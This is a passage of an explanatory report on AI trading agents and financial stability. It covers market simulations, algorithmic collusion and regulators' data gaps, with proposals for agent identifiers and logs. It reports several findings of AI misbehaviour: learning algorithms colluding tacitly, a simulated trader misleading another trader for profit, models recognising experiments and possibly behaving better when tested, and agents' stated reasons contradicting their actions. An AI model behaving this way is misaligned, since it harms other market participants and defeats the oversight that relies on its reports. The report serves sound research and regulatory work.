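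With negative feedback, human groups had settled near 60 within about ten periods. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 about 25. With positive feedback, people and GPT-3.5 both produced large swings, while GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60. The models followed trends in the same market as people did, but their strategies were less varied. GPT-4 failed to converge when it could see its reasoning from only one earlier period, so a setting that a developer might choose to save money can change how a market behaves.

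Just before the price turned in one GPT-3.5 bubble, an agent wrote that it expected a further rise, but its numerical forecast was 2.5 lower than the one before. This mismatch should interest anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading their explanations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute it to the randomness built into the model's output.

Other early work was reassuring. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a type of experiment where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models usually traded close to the asset's fundamental value, meaning the value its future income justifies, and their final wealth varied less than people's did.

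Results from newer and more varied models complicate these findings. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from five providers in a similar forecasting market, with a fundamental value of 60. It counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five of six human groups had produced one. When all six agents ran on the same model, four models produced a bubble every time and a fifth model did so in 40% of runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, the price stayed at or very near 60. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

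Bubbles came mainly from models of intermediate ability, which chased price trends without estimating what the asset was worth. The weakest models could not extrapolate a trend well enough to inflate a bubble, and the strongest calculated the asset's fundamental value. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and none with it off.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Two had always produced bubbles on their own, and the other four never had. About half of the 50 runs with this line-up produced a bubble, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Using different models therefore doesn't guarantee a stable price if the agents adapt to each other. However, this result comes from a single combination of models, and others might be steadier.

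The adaptation was clearest when one capable model joined five agents running on Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, but switched to predicting the other agents' forecasts when this lost money. It earned an average of 536 points a period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously. It earned 320 points, and the bubbles formed more slowly. A firm that had tested Gemini 3 Flash only alongside copies of itself would have missed this adaptation, because its forecasts in that setting were perfectly steady.

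Real traders place orders as well as making forecasts. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran 20-round auctions with 14 models, usually with 20 agents all using the same one. Each round, a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5%, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. With DeepSeek V3, the price stayed close to 14. With Llama 3.1 70B, the mean squared error was 113.8, so the price was typically off by more than 10. The newer Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 0.05, so an upgrade within one product line can greatly change how accurately a market prices shares.

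Across the models, agents expected recent price rises to continue and were quick to sell shares that had gained. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. During bubbles, they often wrote in their plans that the share was overpriced and that they intended to sell it to someone else later. Ouyang and Sui enlarged the bubbles by telling every agent to chase momentum, and shrank them by telling every agent to concentrate on fundamental value. They suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions. That would be harder in a real market than in a laboratory, where the researchers know the correct value.

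Prompts also dominated the agents' behaviour in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), which simulates a stock market with a working order book. Eight GPT-4o agents received roles such as market maker or speculator and kept to them even when this lost money. The share was worth 28. When trading began at 14, the price rose towards 28 within 15 rounds, but when it began at 56, it stayed far above 28. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents corrected underpricing better than overpricing. The set-up may explain some of this difference, because two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic, none was told to be pessimistic, and the rules banned short selling, the usual way to bet against an overpriced share.

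These patterns persist in larger simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents, in which optimistic beliefs spread until they produced bubbles. Newer studies do not all favour AI agents either. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (September 2026) found that language models reached the competitive price less reliably than people in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers. Behaviour again differed widely between model families.

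Whether AI agents calm or destabilise markets depends on the model, its instructions and the other traders, so the evidence does not support a general claim either way. A regulator would need to know all three factors to predict the result.

### How algorithms learn to collude

Traders can also move a market by all trading less aggressively. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that had private information about an asset and learned to trade by trial and error. The speculators came to earn more than they would have by competing, without communicating or being programmed to cooperate.

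Traders can make more profit if they all hold back from buying. Suppose two funds know that a bond is worth £12 more than its price, and each unit that either fund buys raises the price by £1. If each buys 3 units, the price rises by £6, leaving a profit of £6 a unit, or £18 per fund. But if one fund buys 4.5 units while the other still buys 3, the first makes £20.25. If each fund instead buys the amount that is most profitable given what the other buys, they end up buying 4 units each and making £16. Both therefore do better by holding back, provided that neither buys more. Everyone who relies on the price does worse, because it ends £6 below the bond's true value instead of £4.

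The simulated speculators used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a score for every trade size in every market situation, and after each round it updates the score of the trade it made:

New score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns, and δ sets how much it values future profit. The algorithm usually chooses the trade with the highest score and occasionally tries another. Yang (2025) explained when discussing the paper at a workshop that the algorithms repeatedly play a version of a standard trading game until their behaviour settles.

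Dou and colleagues found two ways for this to end in collusion. The first resembles a threat. If a fund in the example buys 4.5 units, the price rises by £1.50 more than usual, and the other algorithm can learn to respond by trading aggressively for a while. The fund gains £2.25 by deviating but loses £2 in each round of competition that follows, so two such rounds make the deviation unprofitable. This works only if other people's trading is fairly steady. When random orders move the price by £5 in a typical round, nobody can detect an extra £1.50.

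The other route requires no threat and comes from a flaw in how the algorithms learn. Luck affects profits more on large trades than on small ones. Suppose an algorithm tries buying 4.5 units in a round when random buyers push the price up by a further £5. It loses £2.25, gives large trades a low score and seldom tries them again, so it never corrects the score for bad luck. A lucky result distorts the score for less time, because the algorithm repeats the trade and corrects the error. If all the algorithms learn this way, they all become too cautious, and each makes more money because the others are cautious too.

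Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. This matters legally because a competition authority that needs to prove an agreement would have no messages to produce. The economic harm is the same whatever the behavior is called, and a supervisor would find it hard to notice because each firm would have a profitable algorithm that trades modestly and stays within its limits.

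These algorithms are much simpler than AI agents built on foundation models. Q-learning usually needs a very large number of rounds against the same opponents, and real markets rarely stay stable for that long. Language models might need fewer rounds because their training data describes such strategies, and *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* cites separate research on collusion between language models that set prices. Agents might also combine the two technologies. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated trader that used reinforcement learning to direct a language model's posts on a social feed. The trader learned to mislead another trader that followed market sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

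### What carries over to real markets

The models in these experiments are old. Hansen and Lee presented their work in June 2026 with the same four models, all released by early 2025. Even Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini are no longer the best available. Behaviour has changed sharply between versions of the same model, so the percentages should not be used as forecasts. The findings about how behaviour arises are more durable, such as the finding that a model that is steady on its own can be destabilising among other agents.

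The samples are also smaller than they look. Thirty-two agents running on one model are closer to one person answering 32 times than to 32 people, so Hansen and Lee's comparison effectively has about four AI participants. Several models in *Machine Spirits* had only six runs each.

Some of the models may have recognised the experiment. Saxena and colleagues asked each model to identify the study behind its instructions, and o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could. Gemini 3 Flash also mentioned the price equation, which the instructions had withheld. None of the models could say how high the original bubbles had gone, and none reproduced the human results exactly, so they were not simply reciting those results. But a model that recognises a bubble experiment can also infer that the sensible answer is the fundamental value. This could make capable models behave more calmly in the laboratory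 than they would in an unfamiliar crisis. Hansen and Lee's models seem less affected, since they did not make the inference that the published theory recommends.

In most of these markets, an agent can calculate the correct price with simple arithmetic. It can divide a dividend of 3 by an interest rate of 5% to get 60, without considering what other traders think. Nobody can value a bank's shares this way on a day when the bank may fail. Agents in real markets would have to infer more from other people's trades, which can lead to herding and trend-following.

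The main omission from these simulations is debt. Neither Lopez-Lira nor Ouyang and Sui let their agents borrow, and the forecasting games have no portfolios. No agent faces a lender demanding cash, a risk limit that forces a sale or a client withdrawing money, so the race to sell that Danielsson fears can't arise. Good behaviour in these games is weak evidence of how agents would behave in such a crisis.

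Researchers also wrote the prompts and usually gave every agent the same information. A real firm would add its own data, software and limits, which could make agents more varied or more skilful. The models are also unreliable substitutes for human traders. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a year of trading in which agents could change their investment style every ten days. Their choices only partly matched what theories of human investors predict.

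AI agents have begun trading with real money on a small scale. Saxena and colleagues cite a contest in October 2025 that gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade in live markets. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, reported that Scalable Capital was introducing a service that lets customers trade by typing instructions to an AI assistant. Such trades involve real incentives and prices, but accounts of this size barely move the market, so they can't show how agents behave when their own orders drive the price.

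### Testing real firms together

A stress exercise can include the debts and obligations that the laboratory lacks. The Bank of England ran its first system-wide exploratory scenario in 2023 and 2024, with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. The Bank asked them to imagine a sudden rise in geopolitical tension that moved prices sharply over ten days.

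The exercise had more than one round because each firm's response changes conditions for the others. Firms first reported what they would sell, how much they would try to borrow and which counterparties they would ask for more collateral. The Bank combined the answers, worked out where they conflicted or would move prices further, and went back to the firms with the consequences. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which neither side could have discovered from its own stress test.

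The exercise covered people's plans rather than AI agents, but regulators could adapt it. Each firm could connect a copy of its agent, with its real limits and a realistic portfolio, to a simulated market. The regulator would then see what the agent did instead of what a risk manager expected it to do, and could repeat the crisis thousands of times. Agents that react to each other within seconds would need more than a couple of rounds. The agents might also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

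*Project Logos* (2026) is a simulated financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is building it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, through its innovation centres in London and the euro area. The simulation will compare the language models with managers that follow fixed rules under the same conditions. If both groups sell together after a shock, the cause may be the shock or the portfolio limits. If only the language models sell together, the cause is more likely to lie in the models.

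Besides measuring similarity, BIS plans to find out what makes agents act alike, whether stress and uncertainty amplify their reactions, and which interventions change their behaviour. It also intends to produce a working prototype and a report. The project was still under way in June 2026, and BIS had announced no results.

### A digital twin of the financial system

Project Logos studies an invented market, whereas a digital twin would represent the real one. Engineers use the term for a computer model of a particular machine, such as a jet engine, that they keep updating with readings from its sensors. They can simulate a fault on the model before it occurs in the engine. A twin of the financial system would start each day with firms' actual positions, and a regulator could use it to test, for example, what would happen if a widely used AI model misread that morning's central bank announcement.

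The twin would need data on what each important firm owns, how much cash it has, what it has borrowed and from whom, and when its lenders can demand more collateral. It would also need an estimate of how far prices move when firms sell, both on ordinary days and when buyers disappear. A mistake here could matter more than any detail of the AI, because agents that look harmless in a market with plenty of buyers may cause a crash in one with few.

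The rest of the data concerns behaviour, and is harder to get. Two funds with identical holdings may respond differently because their agents run on different models or have different instructions. The regulator would need to know each agent's foundation model and version, its prompt, the tools and data it uses, and what it may do without approval. Firms regard much of this as a trade secret. It also goes out of date whenever a supplier updates a model, so an annual survey would not be enough. Firms could instead give the regulator copies of their agents to run but not inspect, though someone would have to check that each copy matched the agent in use.

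Regulators could test a twin by checking whether it reproduces past trading days. If it started with the positions firms held one morning and repeatedly failed to produce trading like that afternoon's, they would have little reason to trust its predictions about a crisis. Even to make that comparison, they would need to know which of the afternoon's real orders came from AI agents.

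## What regulators can see today

Regulators collect a great deal of information about banks and markets. They designed most of their reporting requirements before AI agents existed, to check that firms were solvent or to catch insider dealing, so the data rarely identifies the software behind a trade.

| Source | What it records | Usual delay | Can it show that an agent acted? | Can it show which model? |
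|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market data | Prices and volumes | Seconds or minutes | No | No |
| Firms' periodic returns | Capital, loans, holdings, liquid assets | Weeks after the month or quarter ends | No | No |
| EU and UK transaction reports | Each completed trade | Next working day | It can show that some algorithm did | No |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Each order for listed shares and options | Next morning, then several days of corrections | No | No |
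| EU registers of technology suppliers | Contracts with suppliers | Up to a year or more | No | Sometimes the supplier |
| Incident reports | Serious failures and cyberattacks | Hours for the first notice | Only if the firm mentions it | Only if the firm mentions it |
| Surveys of AI use | Firms' own descriptions of their AI | Up to two years | Not for a particular event | Rarely |

### Returns and trading records

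Banks regularly send supervisors figures on their capital, loans, deposits and liquid assets. American banks file a detailed balance sheet every quarter and generally have 30 days to do it. The balance sheet can show that a bank held far fewer government bonds in June than in March, but not whether traders sold them over three months or an agent sold them in ten minutes. Supervisors can still use it to help judge whether the bank could survive a sell-off, whatever the cause.

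Transaction reports come much closer to what a regulator would need. The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments rules, known as MiFID, require investment firms to report each trade to their regulator by the end of the next working day, and Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. A report gives the price, quantity, time, buyer and seller. One field identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. Another, according to the text published by Better Regulation, identifies the person or algorithm that chose the trading venue or other conditions of the order. The two can differ, since *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from execution algorithms, which determine how to carry out the order.

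These fields are the nearest thing regulators now have to the agent identifiers that some people propose. But an "algorithm" can be anything from a ten-line rule to an agent running on the latest foundation model, and the code doesn't show which. Each firm makes up its own codes. It must use a different one for each set of computer code or trading strategy, and use it consistently, but it doesn't have to name the underlying foundation model. Two firms whose agents run on the same model might therefore report "BOND-07" and "ALG4412". If the supplier updated that model, both firms could reasonably keep their codes, because their own software would not have changed.

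Many agents would not appear in these reports as algorithms. When a person and an algorithm both contribute to a decision, the firm uses criteria it set in advance to decide which was primarily responsible. An agent might find a bond, decide that it is overpriced and work out how much to sell, but the report may name only the trader who approved the sale. Managers of hedge funds and other investment funds generally do not file these reports. Their brokers file them instead, naming the fund as the client without knowing how it reached its decision.

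The fields work better for their original purpose, investigating suspected market manipulation. An investigator can spend months on a case and can start by asking the firm what "BOND-07" is and how it works. The codes are much less useful to someone who needs to know within the hour whether sixty of them at sixty firms have anything in common.

British policy is moving towards shorter transaction reports, even though a field for the foundation model would seem an obvious addition. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) final rules, published in 2026 as *PS26/15*, cut the number of fields from 65 to 52, according to HSF Kramer's *Daily FSR update* (2026). They also end reporting for foreign exchange derivatives and for seven million instruments that trade only on EU venues. The FCA expects the changes to reduce the industry's annual reporting costs from £493 million to about £385 million,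 so anyone proposing a new field will have to justify the expense. But firms have until 3 April 2028 to adopt the rules, according to Linklaters' *FCA finalises significant reforms to the UK transaction reporting regime*, and adding a field while they are rebuilding their systems would probably cost less than adding it later.

The United States has a more complete record of share trading than Europe, where transaction reports leave out orders that never led to a trade. After the flash crash of 2010, which lasted minutes, officials took almost five months to publish a full explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, then ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. It follows each order for a listed share or option from creation to execution or cancellation. Brokers submit their data by 8 a.m. on the next trading day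 and then correct errors. The trail links an order to a broker and a customer account, but not to an AI model, and it excludes government bonds.

Political support for the Consolidated Audit Trail has weakened. In 2025, the SEC let brokers stop supplying individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for sharing the trail's cost, and the SEC began a broad review of the trail.

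### Suppliers and incidents

If the main danger is that many firms depend on the same model, regulators might learn more from firms' contracts than from their trades. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Regulators collect the registers once a year and can use them to count how many banks rely on a particular cloud company.

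Counting how many firms rely on a particular AI model is harder. The register's standard form has categories for services such as cloud computing and software licences, but none for AI models. A bank may use a foundation model through its cloud provider, or through a vendor whose trading software has the model built in. The register records subcontractors for a firm's most important functions, so the model's developer may appear there, but a contract doesn't show which version of the model an agent was using at a given time.

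Firms do not agree on what counts as a third-party model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), gives the example of a firm that buys a model and modifies it. Some firms call the result a third-party model and others call it their own, so identical dependencies can look different in the data.

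Incident reports arrive much faster. Under the same EU law, a firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within three days and a final one about a month later. With these deadlines, regulators would learn quickly of an outage at a model supplier or an attacker taking control of a bank's agents.

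Incident reports wouldn't help if a hundred agents all worked as intended and sold the same bond, because no firm would have a failure to report. Even when something has failed, regulators may not learn that AI was involved. The Financial Stability Board found that authorities struggle to identify AI-related cases in general reports on incidents and suppliers. In its 2025 paper on AI, the Bank of England listed reports of AI-related incidents only as a possible future source of information. It also wanted to learn about near misses. Reports of these would be especially valuable for agents, because an agent that its firm stops in time leaves no trace in the market.

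### What the surveys measure

Surveys are the only source of firms' direct answers about agents. The main one in Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), conducted with the FCA. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* put the 2024 sample at 118 firms. The next edition, published on 26 October 2026 and reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), drew responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered the detailed questions about agents.

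The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published another survey between these editions, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covered firms around the world. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarised the survey's findings on agents.

| Survey | What it counted | Result | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, November 2024 | Uses of AI | 55% had some autonomous decision-making; 2% were fully autonomous | Bank of England |
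| Cambridge, April 2026 | Firms | Over half were experimenting with agents; about 21% had gone beyond a pilot | Burges Salmon |
| Bank of England and FCA, October 2026 | Firms | 80% had agents; 2% had agents with broad autonomy | DIGIT |

The two British surveys both put full autonomy at 2%, but the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so they don't show that it stayed level. A bank with one fully autonomous system among fifty would add very little to the 2024 measure but would count as a whole firm in the 2026 one. The samples also differ, and the 2026 figure represents only about two of 105 firms. The regulators warned against comparing the editions directly.

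The larger figures are no easier to interpret. Suppose one bank has an agent that reads research reports and writes summaries, and another has an agent that can sell £50 million of bonds without human approval. Both banks would answer "yes" if asked whether they use agents, even though the first agent can mislead an analyst and the second can move a market. To distinguish them, a survey would need questions about which tools each agent can use, how much it may spend or trade, and which actions need a person's approval.

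The October survey provided some of this information. Of the firms that answered in detail, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed approval for certain actions. Coding and office productivity were the most common uses. The Cambridge researchers found a similar pattern, with four of the five most common uses of AI in back-office work.

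The 2% figure, which has had the most attention, may be the wrong one for financial stability, because an agent doesn't need broad autonomy to take part in a sell-off. A fund could let its agent sell bonds within a fixed limit, and a survey might well class that as acting "within predefined rules". The number of firms that let agents handle money is a better guide. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents for activities such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. This is good evidence that British regulators still have some time.

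The survey is weaker evidence about how much money those agents could move, because it counts firms and not the size of their trades. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes internationally active banks and large or sophisticated trading firms among the more advanced users of AI. If three big trading firms let agents place orders and ninety small lenders don't, the percentage will be low, but the effect on the market could still be large. A survey of firms may also miss their customers' agents. Some firms may let such agents interact directly with their systems, according to a review for the FCA quoted by CIO Dive.

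The British survey also runs only every two years, as Breeden (2026) noted in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the April letter to the Treasury Committee. Breeden later cited a four-month doubling time for the length of software task that AI models can complete, which would mean 64-fold growth between surveys. In the meantime, the Bank relies on supervisors' conversations and occasional rounds of meetings with market participants, including firms it doesn't regulate. These can reveal a change sooner, but only if officials ask the right firm the right question.

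### One sell-off, as the information arrives

Suppose an AI company updates its foundation model on a Monday night. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, a central bank publishes an ambiguous statement. Sixty firms in London have trading agents that run on the updated model, and all sixty agents misread the statement in the same way. Each agent sells £50 million of gilts within ten minutes, so the market has to absorb £3 billion. Every sale is within the firm's limits, and none of the firms knows what the others are doing.

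At 2:10 p.m. on Tuesday, officials at the Bank of England can see that gilt prices have dropped and that volumes are unusually high. The statement is the obvious explanation, but a large fund in trouble would produce much the same pattern.

By 3 p.m., bank staff have telephoned the main dealers. Each dealer knows which of its own clients sold, and several correctly report that clients disliked the statement. But the orders came in electronically, as usual, so the dealers can't tell which came from agents.

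**5 p.m.** No firm has filed an incident report, because no firm's system has failed. A risk manager at one of the sixty firms may have noticed that the agent misinterpreted the statement, but will probably treat this as a bad trade and correct the agent's instructions.

By Wednesday evening, the transaction reports are in and officials can list the sellers. Suppose that 35 of the 60 firms whose agents sold are fund managers, and their brokers reported only the name of the fund. Another ten firms named the trader who approved the sale, and the remaining 15 gave an algorithm code. Forty other firms also have codes on the list, because their conventional algorithms sold when the price began to fall. Officials therefore have 55 codes, and the codes don't show which 15 belong to agents. The agents sold before the conventional algorithms did, so an analyst who noticed the order of the trades could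 draw up a decent list of firms to question.

On Thursday and over the following weeks, supervisors ask the firms what made the decision to sell. Some can answer the same day. Others may need to ask their software vendor which model it uses, and the vendor may need to ask the AI company which version was running. In the October survey, only around half of firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. Nobody can see the common cause until someone compares the answers and finds the same model and the same Monday update in many of them.

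Over the following months, periodic returns confirm that some firms reduced their gilt holdings. The next EU registers may show that several of the sellers' European affiliates have contracts with the same AI company. The next British survey is due in 2028.

The Bank would not have to wait for all this before acting, because a central bank can lend or buy bonds in response to falling prices alone. In autumn 2022, it began buying gilts five days after the government announcement that set off the crisis. But on Tuesday afternoon, it couldn't choose a remedy that fits the cause, such as asking the sixty firms to go back to the previous version of the model, or warn other firms that were about to install the update.

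### What the authorities say they are missing

Other countries' regulators describe similar gaps. The Financial Stability Board received 28 responses to its 2025 survey, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected some data on AI use in finance, mostly through surveys of firms, and more than half of these surveys were voluntary. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Over a third of those with supervisory duties had set up regular reporting on AI.

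Only a few regulators collected any information on whether AI makes firms trade alike. The board concluded that direct indicators, such as a measure of how AI models interact or the results of stress tests, are "not currently available". It suggested substitutes, including a count of how many firms use each widely used model. If sixty of a hundred firms used the same model, for example, 1,770 of the 4,950 possible pairs of firms would share it. The count would measure dependence on the same model better than it would measure similar behaviour, because the other pairs would not necessarily act independently. Ross and colleagues found that models from rival companies also behave alike.

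Some of the missing data would be expensive to collect, and some is missing because of a policy choice. The authorities the board interviewed prefer technology-neutral rules, which treat a bad loan or a failed payment the same way whatever software was involved. Such rules stay simple and don't go out of date with each new technology. But they don't require anyone to record whether an agent was involved, and authorities can't recover that information later through better analysis.

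Most respondents planned to collect more data. Several wanted shorter surveys with a few valuable questions, and one authority attributed its very high response rate to a simple questionnaire. But simple surveys could reveal little about agents, because the simplest question, whether a firm uses them, is also one of the least informative. Adrian has called for better data on both adoption and the models firms depend on. Authorities could collect this with a short questionnaire by asking each firm to name the model behind any agent that can trade or make payments, and to state the largest transaction the agent can complete alone.

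Regulators can sometimes detect dependence on a model without asking firms. The board cites a 2024 working paper in which Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. If trading changes when one company's service goes down, some traders were probably relying on it. The method can't identify those traders or distinguish an autonomous agent from a person asking a chatbot for advice, and it produces results only when the service fails.

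## Tools for identifying agents and measuring how alike they act

To trace, within an hour, a sell-off on Tuesday to a model update on Monday, officials would need to know which orders came from agents, what those agents had read and done, and which foundation model each one ran on. They would also need to know whether agents at different firms were acting unusually alike, and have a rule for deciding when to worry. Each step relies on the ones before it. For example, if half the agents trade under the name of the person who approved the order, any measure of how alike agents act will miss those agents.

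| Step | Inputs | Output | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | Firms' registers of agents; a code on each order | Orders sorted by agent and responsible firm | Changes to trading and reporting systems | A firm reports only the trader who approved the order, or keeps an old code after the agent changes |
| Record its actions | What the agent read, which tools it used, who authorised it | A log that investigators can follow | Agreeing on a common format | Entries are missing, or the agent's stated reason isn't the real one |
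| Map its suppliers | Contracts, vendors' disclosures, model versions | The share of trading that depends on each model | Getting vendors to disclose, and keeping the map current | A vendor's product conceals the model inside it |
| Measure likeness across firms | Each agent's net orders over short intervals | An estimate of r, the average correlation between agents' orders | Combining confidential data | Calm days hide how agents behave under stress |
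| Raise an alert | Likeness, shared models, prices, firms' borrowing | A warning to an official who can act | Staff to investigate | Officials get too many false alarms, or firms learn to stay below the threshold |

### Agent identifiers

The algorithm codes in today's transaction reports differ from firm to firm and don't identify the foundation model. An agent identifier would link each order, payment or message to the agent that made it and to the person or firm responsible. The identifier could be short, for example the 20-character code that already identifies the firm in transaction reports, followed by a number for the agent and another for its version. A register entry linked to the identifier would hold details such as the agent's purpose, the manager responsible for it, its foundation model and vendor, and the largest order it may place without approval.

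The firm would have to assign the code, because nobody else knows when it has built or changed an agent. A regulator or an industry-funded body could hold a copy of the register. Officials could then look up sixty codes at once instead of calling sixty firms, and would find that "BOND-07" and "ALG4412" ran on the same model.

The rules for awkward cases matter more than the format. If an agent picks the bond and the amount and a trader only clicks "approve", the order should carry the agent's code as well as the trader's name. If a research agent advises a portfolio agent that instructs an execution algorithm, the report should include the code of the agent that chose what to sell. When a supplier updates a model, the firm should issue a new version number even though its own software hasn't changed.

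Some agents would still go unreported. If a customer connects a home-made agent to a brokerage account, the agent may look just like a person typing, so the broker may not know there is anything to report.

The cost of adding a field for the model version is hard to estimate. The FCA expects its shortened transaction reports to cost the industry £385 million a year, an average of about £7 million per field. One more field should cost less than that average once the reporting system is running. But the model version would take more work to report than a price, which firms can copy automatically, because they would have to ask suppliers for the version and keep checking it.

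With the codes in next-day reports alone, officials could have found the common model in about a day instead of several weeks. To find it in minutes, they would have needed trading venues to pass on the codes as orders arrived.

### Agent logs

The identifier shows which agent sold a bond but not what led it to sell. For that, investigators need an agent log, which records the agent's inputs, tool calls, authorisations and actions. One of the sixty agents in the sell-off might have produced an entry like this:

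| Field | Example | Would the regulator receive it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | The firm's code, agent 07, version 12 | Yes |
| Foundation model | Exact version, updated on Monday at 11:10 p.m. | Yes |
| Trigger | Central bank statement, received at 2 p.m. | Only the category, "news" |
| Tools used | News feed, price query, order system | No |
| Authority | May sell up to £60 million without approval; limit set by a named manager | Only the limit |
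| Action | Sold £50 million of ten-year gilts at 2:03 p.m. | Yes |
| Stated reason | The agent's own explanation | Only on request |

Large banks think they can record much of this. In a July 2026 reply to a Financial Stability Board consultation, JPMorgan Chase described the controls it was building. It suggested giving each agent its own identifier and recording which person, software service or other agent had invoked, approved, configured or supervised it. Depending on the use, the records might also cover what triggered the agent, what it retrieved, its plans, its use of memory and tools, and which actions it had permission to take. When one agent delegates to another, the bank wants firms to be able to reconstruct who authorised any important action and how that authority passed along the chain.

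These recommendations come from a single bank, JPMorgan, which acknowledged in its reply that many such practices are at an early stage and unevenly used. It also argued against uniform controls and fixed technical requirements, because agents differ in what they can do and the technology is changing. That is reasonable for a bank managing its own risk, but a regulator can't compare sixty logs if each firm has chosen different fields. The bank's list of what to trace also omits the foundation model's version, which officials would most need to find a cause shared by several firms.

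JPMorgan did support common standards in one area, where agents from different organisations deal with each other. It wants a shared way to establish who is acting, with what authority and within what limits. The bank also pointed out that a firm using a supplier's agent may depend on the supplier for the necessary information, and suggested that policymakers set minimum expectations for suppliers.

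The agent's stated reason is the least trustworthy part of the log. In one of the forecasting experiments, an agent's explanation contradicted its forecast. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. So even a complete log may not explain why an agent sold. Investigators can rely more on the record of what the agent received and did. They can also rerun the agent without the central bank statement, keeping the other inputs the same, to see whether its decision changes.

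Storing agents' logs is fairly easy. If a thousand agents each log 2,000 steps a day at five kilobytes a step, they produce 10 gigabytes a day, which fits on a phone. Comparing the entries is harder. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, uses algorithms to search reports of securities transactions for signs of manipulation, because there are far too many for people to read. As *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out, this works only because the data arrive in a highly standardised form. Agents' prompts and explanations are not standardised, so it makes sense for firms to keep the full logs and send regulators only a few standard fields.

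### Counting the models beneath the agents

With a complete register, a regulator could calculate how heavily the market depends on each foundation model. Competition authorities measure the concentration of an industry with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If three models account for 50%, 30% and 20% of agents' trading, the index is:

H = 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

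The figure of 0.38 is also the probability that two randomly chosen pounds of agents' trading depend on the same model. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives about 2.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 equally used models.

The index depends on whether the regulator counts firms or trading. Suppose that half of all firms use model A, 30% use B and 20% use C, but the firms on C are large and do 70% of the trading, while those on A do 20% and those on B do 10%. The index is 0.38 by number of firms but 0.54 by trading, which is more concentrated than an even split between two models. Trading is the better basis for studying a sell-off.

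Counting vendors instead of models can cause an even bigger error. Ten software vendors with equal shares give an index of 0.10, which looks diverse. If six of them build on one foundation model and the other four each use a different one, the index for models is 0.40. A vendor may regard its choice of model as a trade secret, or may switch models to save money without telling its customers.

There is still little evidence on how concentrated the supply of AI to British finance is. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting of a panel that the Bank and the FCA convened from industry and academia. Some members had surveyed their professional contacts and reported concentration particularly in models and computing power, where firms had few alternatives. They also found that firms were relying more on AI that suppliers host and run for them.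 A survey of contacts can't produce reliable market shares, but it suggests which areas a proper survey should cover.

AI companies could supply some of the missing information. They can see which customers use each model version, but not always for what purpose, and a bank may get its model through a cloud provider rather than directly from the AI company. Danielsson and Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre, proposed that authorities record AI use by division, such as credit or treasury, along with how each system was trained and where it came from. They also warned that different suppliers may retrain their models at about the same time. A supplier map should therefore include release dates, so officials know which firms have just changed models.

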